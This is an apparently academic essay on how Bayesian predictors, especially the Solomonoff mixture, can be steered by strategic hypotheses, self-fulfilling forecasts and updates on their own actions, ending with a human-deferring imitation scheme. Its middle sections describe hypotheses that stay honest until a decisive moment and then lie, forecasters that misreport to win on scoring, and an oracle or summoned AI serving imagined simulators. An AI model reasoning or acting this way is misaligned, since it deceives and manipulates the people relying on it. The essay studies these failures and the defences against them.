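No program can compute the Solomonoff mixture, so the reasoners, who live inside a program, can't simulate a world in which people have its true forecasts. Anyone they can simulate must be using a computable substitute, and people who want answers in a reasonable time will choose one that gives slow programs little or no weight. A program that grows a civilisation from a few cells is extremely slow, so the reasoners would influence only the ideal prior, which they can't simulate anyone using, and not the substitutes that people do use. Even if a substitute did run the reasoners' program, they could predict its users exactly only by simulating a universe that contains a computer simulating them,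 and each layer would run more slowly than the one around it.

One answer is that people often predict a process without running it. An expert on a panel of ten can guess which member a minister will trust, and tailor the advice accordingly, without modelling every neuron in the minister's brain. Reasoners could similarly learn enough about a predictor to influence it. Another answer is that if a world did contain an oracle for the Solomonoff forecasts, the reasoners could simulate that world up to the first consultation and then simulate what follows each possible output. Their program would need one extra bit for every bit of the output, but so would every rival program, because no program can compute the oracle's output.

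The second answer saves the argument only for worlds with an oracle that no computer could imitate, and as far as anyone knows, ours isn't one. For computable predictors, the reasoners must be able to forecast with less computation than the predictor's own search uses. This is quite possible if the predictor runs a crude search through all short programs, because most of that computation is wasted. It would be impossible if the predictor already made the best use of its computing power, because no component could then predict better with the same amount of computation.

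A predictor can also penalise programs for running time. The speed prior adds the logarithm of the number of steps to a program's length, so running for $2^{200}$ steps adds 200 bits. This would heavily penalise programs in which civilisations evolve. Xu thinks it might reduce their weight but doesn't count on it, since some universe might produce reasoners quickly. He also cites an argument by the researcher Evan Hubinger that a fast program may save time by searching for another program and running whatever it finds, even if that second program is inefficient.

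The objection restricts the argument considerably, though it doesn't affect the claim about the ideal mixture. The argument applies to a mixture of twenty programs with a time limit only if one of the programs contains such reasoners or could produce them within that limit.

### Errors that a guarantee allows

The log-loss bound limits the mixture's total excess loss over the intended model to that model's length in bits. So with enough data, reasoners who keep giving false forecasts lose all their influence, whatever their reasons. On this view, the problem disappears if users provide plenty of data before asking anything important.

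But reasoners who match the intended model's forecasts keep whatever lead they started with. Suppose that lead is 150 bits and the honest shortcut is too long to matter. When the important questions begin, the reasoners can leave one channel in 1,000 honest and use the rest to lie. Each lie that is discovered reduces their lead by about ten bits, because only the honest thousandth of their weight survives. The intended model therefore catches up after about fifteen discovered lies. A single lie is enough for the reasoners if the users are deciding whether to build something they can't later switch off.

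Nobody can say how much data would be enough, either, because the length of the shortest intended model is uncomputable. A hypothesis loses no weight for a false prediction that nobody checks, as with the gate that no diver inspected. The guarantee also assumes that some program in the mixture generates the record, an assumption that can fail if the world responds to the mixture's forecasts.

### Should a good prior believe it?

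Some people accept every step of the argument but deny that it describes an attack. They argue that if the Solomonoff prior is the right way to assign probabilities, and it gives most of its weight to universes whose inhabitants will determine the next reading, then we should expect those inhabitants to determine it. Taking this into account would be good reasoning, just as it would be if the prior predicted a storm.

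This is a fair challenge, but it depends on the prior being right about how likely the data are to be used for prediction. A Solomonoff hypothesis concerns a sequence of symbols, and nothing in the prior implies that the sequence reaches a computer or that anyone uses it to make predictions. Under the prior, the data could just as well describe the inside of a star. If the data turn out to come from an instrument connected to a predictor at a moment of great importance, that is an enormous coincidence under the prior, and programs that make it less of a coincidence get more weight. The saving $A$ is the size of that coincidence in bits.

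We wouldn't reason this way, because we know that anyone who makes inferences about a universe from inside it must be a physical thing with some source of data. We therefore aren't surprised that our data come from such a source. Someone who was surprised to be a person and not a stone, and concluded that a creator who likes people must have arranged it, would be making a similar mistake. If this diagnosis is right, much of the reasoners' advantage comes from a fact that a sensible prior would already include.

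The reasoners win only if the total bit count favours them, and their programs also make the risky prediction that the data will depart from ordinary physics at some important moment. Each important moment that passes without a departure counts slightly against them. If their programs spread the departure evenly over 1,000 important moments, 500 uneventful ones eliminate half of their weight, which is a loss of one bit.

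### Hypotheses about the agent's own inputs

In her review of Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy identifies the same flaw and draws a more general conclusion. She calls an agent Cartesian if its hypotheses refer directly to its own inputs and actions, as though it looked at the world from outside. A theory of physics doesn't predict an agent's inputs until we add a bridge rule, which specifies the part of the physical world those inputs correspond to. The $R$ bits in the intended model encode such a rule. Simulators can make their own rule shorter, because they can encode the agent's point of view in whatever part of their universe is simplest to specify.

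Kosoy illustrates this with a story in which seven wizards, whose world is about to fall to monsters, summon a highly intelligent being that has no memories and strongly wants to help whoever summoned it. It soon understands their physics better than they do, but is still bothered by not knowing why it sees the world through its own eyes and not a milkmaid's. So it develops "metacosmology", a theory of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what such life tends to want. It finds that many civilisations would simulate exactly its point of view, decides that the simulators are its true summoners, and starts serving them.

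Kosoy argues that this scenario doesn't require unlimited computing, only a preference for simple explanations, Cartesian hypotheses, and enough intelligence to work out some metacosmology. She therefore doubts that a speed prior would help, and thinks that a robust defence probably has to give up the Cartesian form. If hypotheses described only the physical world, the true theory would not be penalized for the complexity of $R$, and the simulators would lose their main advantage, though a universe containing simulators would still be one of the possibilities. She says that her picture is informal and that the formal analysis is still to come.

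Another commentator replied to Kosoy that people don't behave like the summoned being. No cosmological argument would persuade him to stab his family, because the people in front of him motivate him more than any abstraction does, and a well-designed AI could likewise stop and ask when its motives conflicted. Kosoy answered that people do cut each other open when they believe that surgery will help, so strange beliefs can lead to strange actions. She also argued that a system that stops at every slight conflict will never do anything, while one that ignores slight conflicts will overlook this one too, since a Cartesian agent would find the simulators' hypothesis astronomically more likely than the truth. Her answer is convincing only if the difference in bits between the two hypotheses really is that large, and nobody has estimated it.

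### An honest oracle

*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* does not use the universal prior. It describes an oracle, a superintelligent machine that always tries honestly to predict what people will observe. In its example, a neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, and the humans ask the oracle how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they fight, and how likely if they give in.

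By any ordinary calculation, the humans would win a war and the President would be pleased. But the oracle considers how easy it would be to simulate a moment like this one, since the simulation would need only an oracle and its inputs. There might be millions of simulated cases for every real one, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It reasons that the most likely purpose of such a simulation is to influence real oracles that reason in this way. It estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than the humans' are, and infers that the simulators would probably favour the aliens and so would show the President approving if it recommended giving in. It therefore tells the humans that giving in is more likely to earn approval.

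This arrangement has two faults, according to the post. The first is that the oracle's probabilities differ from the humans' because it thinks the humans may not exist. A farmer whose land goes to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate him in such detail just to influence an oracle, and the oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if he were real. The second fault, which the post treats as more serious, is that the humans asked for a probability when they needed an expected value. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated cases for each real one, but a real decision affects a billion times as much as a simulated one. The oracle is right to bet 1,000 to 1 that it is in a simulation. But weighted by what is at stake, the real case counts for a million times as much as all the simulated ones together, so the humans should decide as if their case were real.

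The two versions correspond closely. The many simulations in the oracle's case play the same role as one simulation in a place with a very short description, and the simulators' computing power plays the same role as a short program for their universe. The computing gap matters less for the oracle, because it only reasons about the simulators and never has to run them. So Solomonoff induction seems inessential, in that the same failure can arise without it. But the oracle version has its own demanding assumptions. It needs an agreed way to count observers, which is notoriously hard in an infinite universe, and an oracle that would risk the outcome of a war on such a count. According to the post, probably none of this matters in practice, at least for some time.

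It also fits Kosoy's diagnosis better than one might expect, given that its remedy is different. The humans asked what the oracle would later observe, and anyone who can forge those observations can make an answer correct without changing anything the humans care about.

### Whose goals these are

The simulators, not the oracle, want the aliens to have the land. If the oracle wants anything, it wants to predict correctly, and it would have recommended war if it had judged the simulators' preferences differently. The simulators may not exist, but the oracle's belief in them is enough to change its answer.

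In the Solomonoff version, the aims are just as far from the mixture. A component might consist of a rule for updating a grid and a rule for reading one cell. Its code contains no preferences, since the rule updates cells in the same way whatever pattern they form. The preferences belong to creatures that appear in the grid after an immense number of steps. The component still counts as agent-like, because running it produces planners whose plans determine its output. But saying that the component wants something is a loose way of saying that its inhabitants do, and they may well want different things from one another.

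As in the dam example, we can't tell from the forecasts what the forecaster's aims are. Xu considers civilisations that might value good prediction for its own sake. They would forecast unimportant matters accurately with no plan to betray anyone. He isn't sure even these would be harmless, since they might want our universe to become more predictable.

The mixture needs no aim for any of this to happen, because it only takes a weighted average of its hypotheses' predictions. If two civilisations each hold 45 per cent of the weight, and one predicts 1 because it wants a high forecast while the other predicts 0 because it wants a low one, the average is near 0.5, which suits neither. If one civilisation held 90 per cent of the weight, the same calculation would give a forecast close to the one it wanted.

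## When the mixture's outputs change its own evidence

By keeping the diver out of the water, the low forecast prevented a fact from entering the mixture's record. A forecast can also change the facts. If a trusted newspaper predicts that a bank will fail, customers withdraw their money, and the bank may fail because of the prediction. A mixture whose forecasts have this effect updates its weights on evidence it helped to produce, so a component can gain weight from an outcome that would not have happened without the mixture's forecast.

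### Predict-O-Matic

In Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), a machine whose only job is to predict accurately ends up interfering with the world. If it predicts that stocks will rise, people buy and stocks rise. An engineer in the story points out that the machine's answer to a question is the observation it expects, so the probability of the observation given the prediction is the probability of an event given itself, which is one. A predictor built for accuracy may therefore come to favour predictions that make themselves true.

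John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that this wouldn't happen by default. A learning algorithm looks for patterns in data about itself as it would in any other data. Its picture of the world may include a machine called Predict-O-Matic, but nothing marks that machine as itself. If it tries to simulate the machine in detail, the simulated machine has to do the same, and so on without end, so it will probably use a rough description of the machine's behaviour instead. Maxwell also thinks that the engineer gets the timing wrong, because a predictor can't take its prediction as given while it is still working it out. He gives the example of a stock analyst who is about to publish a column calling a company overvalued. She realises that the column would make investors sell, so she looks for one that would still be true after people had read it. A predictor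 won't perform this extra search unless something has added that step.

Another commenter described a way around the endless simulation. Suppose the predictor's rough description of itself is "the box on the desk makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips". Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. The lower the answer, the less they will do to protect the records and the more paper and paperclips they will buy. The description therefore implies that the box will give the lowest answer that would make itself true. The predictor gives this answer because it would be correct, so the predictor's belief in the description makes the description accurate.

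Lukas Finnveden identified what seems to be the main source of the disagreement. If a predictor learns from a fixed set of past cases, its predictions can't affect the answers, and Maxwell's account is plausible. If it instead makes a prediction, waits for the outcome and then learns from its error, training will favour models that take the prediction's effects into account. Maxwell replied that this sounded like reinforcement learning, which wasn't the design he had in mind.

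A Bayesian mixture that publishes its forecasts before the outcomes arrive is learning in the way Finnveden described. Suppose that when the mixture announces a probability $q$ for some event, the event's true probability becomes $f(q)$. A component that knows $f$ and can calculate $q$ will forecast $f(q)$ and gain weight because it is right. While its weight is small, the other components determine $q$, and it merely predicts the consequences. Once it has nearly all the weight, $q$ is nearly its own forecast, so it can be accurate only by forecasting some $p$ for which $f(p)=p$. Such a $p$ is a fixed point, a forecast that is true once people have heard it. There may be several, and accuracy doesn't determine which one the component will forecast. Demski made the related point in the thread that a system that explicitly looks for fixed points can influence the world by choosing among them.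 A planner that wants a low reservoir could pick the fixed point that lowers it while still forecasting accurately.

### Sampled predictions that make themselves true

Vanessa Kosoy gave a simpler feedback argument in the same thread, which doesn't need any component to contain information about $f$. Suppose a predictor is asked what the next president will say at the inauguration. A list of every possible speech with its probability would be impossibly long, and the single most probable speech would be very untypical, so the sensible choice is to sample one. For a Bayesian mixture, this amounts to sampling a hypothesis according to its weight and then an outcome from that hypothesis. If sampling a hypothesis makes it true, the evidence will support it and its weight will rise, so the predictor will sample it more often.

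This feedback need not favour any particular hypothesis. Suppose that whenever the mixture samples a hypothesis, the outcome follows that hypothesis's probabilities. The outcome then has the same probabilities that the mixture gave it, so each hypothesis's expected weight does not change, as in the rain example. One hypothesis may come to dominate, but which one does depends on chance.

When making a prediction helps it come true, and does so more for some predictions than others, the feedback favors those predictions. Kosoy's model has two outcomes, A and B. If the machine predicts A, then A happens 99 per cent of the time, and if it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine doesn't account for this effect. It treats the rounds as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and tries to learn the bias. If it predicts B with frequency $f$, then B happens with frequency $f+0.01(1-f)$, which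 is greater than $f$ until $f$ reaches one. So in the limit the machine predicts B every time, as long as its prior gives some probability to every range of biases.

The machine approaches this limit slowly, though. If it starts with all biases equally likely, a million rounds lower its expected probability for A only from 50 to about 44 per cent, because each new round changes the probability less as the record grows. If A came true only half the time when predicted, the same million rounds would lower it to below 0.1 per cent.

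Every hypothesis in this model is a coin with a fixed bias. None of them plans anything or prefers one outcome to another, though someone who watched the machine for long enough might conclude that it wanted B.

### What a scoring rule rewards

The planner that wanted weight for its own sake reported its true beliefs because exaggerating would have worsened its expected log loss. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster always maximises the expected score by reporting what they believe. This argument for honest reporting assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

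Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop the assumption. Their forecaster knows $f$ and chooses the report $p$ with the best expected score when the outcome has probability $f(p)$. They treat a report as honest if it is a fixed point. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they construct cases in which the only fixed point isn't the best report. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the best report for a randomly chosen smooth $f$ is almost never a fixed point, except possibly where it gives some outcome a probability of zero or one.

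The reason is easy to see for two outcomes and the logarithmic score. The expected score is

$$E(p)=f(p)\log_2 p+(1-f(p))\log_2(1-p),$$

and at a fixed point its slope is

$$E'(p)=f'(p)\,\log_2\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A tiny misreport barely lowers the expected score through lost accuracy, because the scoring rule is proper. But it also makes one outcome slightly more likely, and the forecaster scores better when the outcome they thought more probable occurs. At the fixed point, where the forecast equals the probability it brings about, the slope of the expected score is zero only if the forecast has no influence there or is exactly one half. Otherwise the forecaster gains by misreporting slightly in whichever direction makes the outcome more predictable.

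Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that predicts a bank run. The probability of a run, after readers have seen the forecast, is

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9),$$

so the paper could honestly announce 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Under the logarithmic score, the best report turns out to be about 97 per cent, which makes the true probability about 94 per cent. To improve its score, the newspaper would all but guarantee a run that an honest forecast of 10 per cent would probably have prevented.

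Changing the scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues find proper rules that keep the best report arbitrarily close to the true probability if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But the penalty for a given error must be exponentially larger in some parts of the scale than in others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do this, and the remaining error grows at least in proportion to the influence. In their simulations with five outcomes, random linear influence and a quadratic rule, the distance between the reported and true lists of probabilities averaged 0.10 for the best report. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, but constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in the paper's model.

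These theorems are about a forecaster who chooses its report to get a better score. A mixture doesn't choose its forecast for that reason, so the theorems apply to its strategic components more than to the mixture itself. A strategic component with 1 per cent of the weight has little to gain from exaggerating, because it barely moves the average. Oesterheld and colleagues prove something similar for prediction markets, where the equilibrium price is close to a fixed point if every trader is small. Since a mixture works like a market in which weight plays the role of wealth, the incentive to exaggerate should be weak when many strategic components each hold little weight and strong once one of them holds most of it.

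They also describe a procedure that does not reward the forecaster for influencing the outcome. The forecaster treats the latest outcome probabilities as fixed, finds the best report for them, publishes it, and repeats. The procedure can settle only at fixed points. In the bank example, a first forecast of 55 per cent leads gradually to 10 per cent, while a first forecast of 65 per cent leads to 90 per cent. The first forecast therefore determines whether the bank is likely to survive, even though nobody is trying to cause or prevent a run.

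### Choosing where to look

An output can also affect the evidence by determining what is observed next. Suppose the dam has an east gate and a west gate, and an inspector can measure only one of them each day. A mixture contains two components, A and B. At the east gate, A gives the actual reading a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.6. At the west gate, the figures are reversed. Each day, the component with more weight chooses the gate it predicts better, so A would choose the east gate and B would choose the west.

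Let A start with 0.55 of the weight. It sends the inspector east, and the reading multiplies A's odds against B by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A is now further ahead, so it chooses again. After $n$ days the odds are

$$\frac{w_n(A)}{w_n(B)}=\frac{0.55}{0.45}\times 1.5^{\,n}.$$

If B starts ahead, the same thing happens in the other direction. If the gates alternate instead, each day at the west gate cancels a day at the east gate.

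| Days | Weight of A, starting at 0.55 | Weight of A, starting at 0.45 | Weight of A, gates alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.647 | 0.353 | 0.647 |
| 2 | 0.733 | 0.267 | 0.550 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.097 | 0.647 |
| 10 | 0.986 | 0.014 | 0.550 |

The readings are genuine, and Bayes' rule was applied to each one correctly. A does predict the inspector's readings better than B. But A and B predict equally well across both gates, and a small difference in their starting weights determined which one looked better.

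When a reading from the west gate matters, the mixture now predicts it less well. It would have given the actual reading a probability of 0.735 at the start, but after ten days of inspections in the east it gives only 0.604. Ten days at the west gate would undo this by returning the odds to 55 to 45, but A won't send anyone there.

Economists study a closely related problem. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) defines a Berk-Nash equilibrium as a state in which the agent's beliefs best fit the data its actions produce, and its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. The dam has two resting states of this general kind, one with A in charge and the inspector always at the east gate, and the other with B in charge and the inspector always at the west gate. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) proves, for a short-sighted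 agent and under a technical condition, that if the frequencies of the agent's actions converge, they converge to such an equilibrium.

A mixture that controls its evidence may cycle between components instead of locking in to one. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) describes an agent with two possible models and no equilibrium. One of its actions sometimes has a result that one model rules out. The other model then fits better, but it recommends against that action. Something similar happens at the dam if each component chooses the gate it predicts less accurately. A starts ahead with a weight of 0.55, sends the inspector west, and falls to 0.45. B is then ahead and sends the inspector east, which returns A to 0.55, and the cycle repeats.

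### Steering by accident and by plan

The gates example doesn't specify why A sends the inspector east. A's code may contain the line "inspect the east gate" for no reason connected with its forecasts. Or it may contain a planner that has worked out where A's forecasts are better and sends the inspector there to keep A's influence. The weights follow the same path in both cases, so we can't tell from them which kind of program A is.

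In a mixture of many components, accidental steering can come to look deliberate. Some components happen to send the inspector to gates where they forecast well, and others to gates where they forecast badly. The latter lose weight whenever they choose the gate. Eventually, most of the components that still choose gates pick ones where they forecast well, although none of them may have chosen a gate for that reason.

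Steering can also arise between a predictor and the people who use it. Demski described someone who often asks a machine what they will do next, and who tends to do what it predicts if they can. The machine starts by predicting in the usual way, but its predictions make the person's behaviour a little more regular. The machine then learns these regular patterns, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Demski argues that the two together are in effect optimising for predictions that come true, although neither is trying to bring this about.

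To tell habit from planning, someone would have to change the consequences and see whether the behaviour changes. Suppose the engineers swap the instruments at the two gates, so that A now forecasts the west gate better. A program with a habit of inspecting the east gate will keep doing so and lose weight, while a planner whose goal is to gain weight, and which understands the swap, will send the inspector west. The test isn't conclusive, because a planner might have inspecting the east gate as its goal and accept a loss of weight to achieve it. A component is a strategic hypothesis only if it chooses the gate for the effects of that choice, and the example works just as well without such a component.

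### Whether an action is evidence

So far the components have gained and lost weight only on readings from the world. A mixture whose components have action channels also produces actions, and it may or may not update on those. Let $h_{k-1}$ be the history before step $k$, in which the system takes the action $a_k$ and receives the observation $o_k$. Ordinary conditioning updates on both:

$$w_{\text{ord}}(p\mid h_t)\;\propto\; w(p)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_p(a_k\mid h_{k-1})\;\nu_p(o_k\mid h_{k-1},a_k).$$

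The interventional update leaves out the probabilities of the actions:

$$w_{\text{int}}(p\mid h_t)\;\propto\; w(p)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_p(o_k\mid h_{k-1},a_k).$$

Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, derive both the ordinary Bayesian mixture and the Bayesian control rule from one engineering problem. A designer has a set of controllers, each made for a different environment, but doesn't know which environment the system will face. The designer wants a single controller that departs as little as possible, on average, from the one made for the actual environment. If the designer measures the departure over actions and observations in the usual way, the solution is the ordinary Bayesian mixture. If the designer instead treats past actions as interventions, meaning events the system itself caused, the solution is the Bayesian control rule.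 At each step, the system draws one of the controllers according to its interventional weight, uses it to choose the action, and then updates the weights on the resulting observation.

They explain the difference with a statistician who is modelling a series of numbers. She observes the first number and updates her beliefs, then uses her model to simulate a second. She shouldn't update on the second number, because it only reflects what she already believed. Now suppose the source of the series receives her simulated number and produces a third that depends on it. The third number is evidence, and she has to take the second into account to interpret it, but the second is still not evidence. Formally, she replaces the probability that each hypothesis gave to the second number with 1, because she set the number herself. The factor is then the same for every hypothesis and cancels. Ortega and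 Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, give the intuition that an agent can learn from observations that surprise it, but its own choices can't surprise it. Ortega's later universal mixture follows the same rule.

The two components in the earlier example share an observation channel but open the sluice with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Under the interventional update, their weights stay at 0.75 and 0.25 forever, and the mixture opens the sluice with probability 0.7 each day. Under ordinary conditioning, a single opening raises the first component's weight to 0.675/0.7, or about 0.96. If the sluice stays shut instead, that weight falls to 0.075/0.3, or 0.25.

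### Drawing one component and keeping it

On average, ordinary conditioning hasn't moved the weight at all, since 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.25 is 0.75 again, apart from rounding. The same holds at every step in which the mixture draws its own action:

$$\sum_a M(a\mid h)\,\frac{w(p\mid h)\,\nu_p(a\mid h)}{M(a\mid h)}=w(p\mid h).$$

Here $M(a\mid h)$ is the mixture's probability for the action, which cancels, and the remaining probabilities sum to one.

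But the first component's weight doesn't stay near 0.75. Two openings in a row raise it to 0.996, and two days with the sluice shut lower it to 0.04. As a component gains weight, the mixture more often takes the action that component favours, and each such action is further evidence for it. The weight's expected next value always equals its current value, and a sequence of numbers between zero and one with that property must settle down. Here it can settle only at zero or one, because anywhere in between, the next action would still change the odds by a fixed factor. Since the average has to remain 0.75, the first component ends up dominant with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25.

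There is a simpler way to describe the result. Multiplying the mixture's action probabilities over $t$ steps gives

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t}M(a_k\mid h_{k-1})=\sum_p w(p)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu_p(a_k\mid h_{k-1}),$$

because all the components give the same probabilities to the observations and those factors drop out of the weights. The right-hand side is the probability of the same actions if someone draws one component at the start, according to the prior weights, and lets it act alone from then on. The two procedures are indistinguishable from outside. In the mixture nobody ever makes the draw, but the early actions gradually have the effect of one.

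Statisticians know this equivalence from a theorem Joseph Doob proved in 1949, and some use it deliberately. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) explains that simulating endless future data from a Bayesian model, updating on each value, and reading off the parameter at the end is the same as drawing the parameter once from the current posterior. Statisticians who do this know that the simulated data contain no information about the world, whereas a mixture that updates on its own actions treats similar data as evidence about the world.

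Over 100 days, both updates lead to about 70 openings on average. With the interventional update, the system opens the sluice on about 70 days in almost every run. With ordinary conditioning, about three runs in four have roughly 90 openings, and the rest have roughly 10. Ordinary conditioning therefore makes the system more consistent from day to day, although the consistency began with a few random draws.

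### False beliefs that actions support

Locking in is fairly harmless while the components agree about the world, but it becomes a problem when components that act differently also make different predictions. Suppose the component that usually opens the sluice assigns high water a probability of 0.6 each day, while the one that usually keeps it shut assigns 0.2. At weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the mixture's forecast of high water is 50 per cent. If the mixture then happens to open the sluice, ordinary conditioning on that action raises the forecast to 59 per cent before anyone has looked at the river.

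*Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such mistakes delusions and traces them to confounding, where a hidden factor affects both the actions and the observations. In the mixture, the hidden factor is which component is correct, because each component pairs a habit with a belief about the river. Without such a factor, updating on actions does no harm. Updating on someone else's actions is not a mistake either. An experienced keeper opening the sluice is good evidence of high water, because the keeper may have seen the river.

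A delusion of this sort need not fade as evidence comes in. Suppose the true probability of high water is 0.6 each day, but through bad luck the system has kept the sluice shut for several days, and the component with the wrong theory now has nearly all the weight. From then on, the system's own actions provide about 2.5 bits of evidence a day for that component on average, while the river provides only about 0.55 bits against it. The net gain is about two bits a day, and there is a real chance that the component will never lose its lead. The log-loss bound still holds, but it now covers the actions as well. The correct component has accumulated a large loss by failing to predict the system's actions, so the mixture can forecast the river badly forever and stay within the bound.

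The interventional update removes this effect. The wrong theory now loses 0.55 bits a day on average, whatever the system does, so the evidence eventually eliminates it.

### The steering that remains

The interventional update leaves the table of inspections unchanged, because every change in A's weight there came from a reading, and readings still count as evidence. The choice of gate no longer counts as evidence for A, but it still determines which readings the mixture gets.

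The interventional update does remove an even faster route to dominance. Suppose the system draws a component each day according to its weight, as the Bayesian control rule requires, and lets it choose the gate. B never chooses the east gate, so under ordinary conditioning a single trip there would reduce B's weight to zero before the inspector had read anything. Under the interventional update, B survives and sometimes gets a turn. But each component's turns favour that component, so drawing at random makes the winner less predictable without preventing lock-in. If A starts with a weight of 0.55, it ends up with nearly all the weight about 63 per cent of the time, and B does otherwise.

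Neither component forecasts both gates well, but adding one that does may not be enough to solve the problem. Let T give the actual reading a probability of 0.9 at both gates, and always choose the west gate. Suppose A has 0.8 of the weight and T has 0.2. If the heavier component always decides, the inspector goes east every day, where A and T forecast equally well, so the weights never change. Under the Bayesian control rule, T chooses the gate about one day in five at first. Each reading at the west gate multiplies T's odds against A by 1.5, and readings at the east gate leave them unchanged, so T eventually has nearly all the weight.

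Ortega and Braun warn that such convergence isn't guaranteed. Two hypotheses may agree everywhere one policy leads and differ only in places another policy would take a long time to reach. If inspecting the west gate took three days of scaffolding, and A's crew took the scaffolding down whenever A had its turn, T would have to be drawn three days running, which has a probability of 0.8 per cent. If the scaffolding took ten days, the probability would be about one in ten million. The system would need to stay with one component long enough to reach the gate, but as Ortega and Braun point out, nobody knows in advance which policy to stay with or for how long.

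## Limiting a strategic hypothesis

A component can change a mixture's output only if it has weight and disagrees with the other components. If component S has weight $s$, and the others together would give an outcome the probability $r$, the mixture gives it

$$M=(1-s)\,r+s\,\nu_S=r+s\,(\nu_S-r).$$

At the cracked gate, S had a weight of 0.8 and forecast 0.1 where H forecast 0.9, so it moved the average by 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.9), or −0.64. When S agreed with H, it didn't change the average. We can calculate this without knowing what goals S has, or whether it has any. So a designer who can't tell which components are strategic can still limit them all by preventing the system from acting alone when components with substantial weight disagree.

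### Acting only on agreement

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a system that works this way. It learns to act as a human demonstrator would, and it can hand any decision back to the demonstrator. In the dam example, the demonstrator might be an experienced keeper. Each component would then be a possible model of the keeper that assigns a probability to every action after every history. The components don't need an observation channel, because the system can copy the keeper without forecasting the river.

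Each decision takes four steps:

1. The system updates the weights on the keeper's past actions only. Its own actions don't count as evidence, so it avoids the delusions that ordinary conditioning can produce.
2. It ranks the components by posterior weight and keeps those that pass a threshold, α. A component passes if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the heavier ones.
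3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept components gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the probability left over, the system asks the keeper to decide.

If $T$ is the set of kept components, the system takes action $a$ by itself with probability $\min_{p\in T}\nu_p(a\mid h)$, and it asks with probability

$$\theta(h)=1-\sum_a \min_{p\in T}\nu_p(a\mid h).$$

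Earlier theorems about imitation assume an environment that restarts, so the learner can start again after a mistake. Cohen and colleagues allow no restarts, even in training, and let the environment respond to actions in any way.

The rule also deals with part of the diver problem, in which S could keep the diver out of the water without losing any of its weight in the mixture. When heavily weighted components disagree, the rule brings in the keeper, whose answer then counts against whichever component was wrong.

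### Three components at the dam

Suppose K is an exactly correct model of the keeper, R is a rough but honest one, and S is strategic. Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and α is 0.05, so all three pass. On an ordinary day, K and S both assign probability 0.7 to opening the sluice, and R assigns 0.6. The lowest probabilities are 0.6 for opening it and 0.3 for keeping it shut, so the system asks the keeper with the remaining probability of 0.1.

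One day a crew is working in the channel below the dam. The keeper would almost certainly leave the sluice shut, but S's planner wants it open.

| | Weight | Open | Keep shut | Weight if the keeper keeps it shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| S | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary mixture | | 0.60 | 0.40 | |
| Lowest of the three | | 0.01 | 0.02 | |

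An ordinary mixture would open the sluice with probability 0.6. The cautious system opens it by itself with probability 0.01 and asks the keeper with probability 0.97. When asked, the keeper opens it with probability 0.01, so the total probability is 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 2 per cent. If the keeper keeps it shut, S drops to 3 per cent of the weight, falls below the threshold, and no longer influences what the system does.

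The result depends on α. With α at 0.2, K would not have met the threshold, but R's disagreement with S would still have led the system to ask. At 0.4, only S would have met it, and the system would have opened the sluice with probability 0.98 and had no chance of asking.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems assume realizability, which here means that one component is exactly right about the demonstrator. Let $w$ be its prior weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of this component ever leaving the kept set is at most $\alpha/w$. The reciprocal of its posterior weight starts at $1/w$ and never rises in expectation, so the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. The component can leave only if that happens, because the set keeps every component whose weight is at least $\alpha$. If $w$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.001, the correct component stays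 in the set forever with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

While the correct hypothesis about the keeper is among those being compared, the system can't choose any action by itself more often than the keeper would, because it uses the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns to the action. The system also asks the keeper with probability $\theta$, and the keeper then takes that action with the usual probability. The action's total probability is therefore at most $1+\theta$ times the keeper's own, so a single step can at most double it. These factors multiply over a long run, so frequent disagreement among the hypotheses is dangerous, in addition to requiring more questions to the keeper.

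The main theorem covers whole runs. Take any event B that could happen in the first $t$ steps, such as a flood in the valley, and let $P$ be its probability if the keeper had made every decision. The probability that B happens under the imitator, with the correct component always in the kept set, is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\Big(\log\frac{t^2 s}{27P}-3\log\log\big(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3P^{1/3}}\big)\Big)^3},\qquad s=|A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

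where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. As $P$ goes to zero, so does the bound, though it shrinks only like a power of the logarithm of $P$. For the total risk, we have to add up to $\alpha/w$ for the chance that the correct component drops out.

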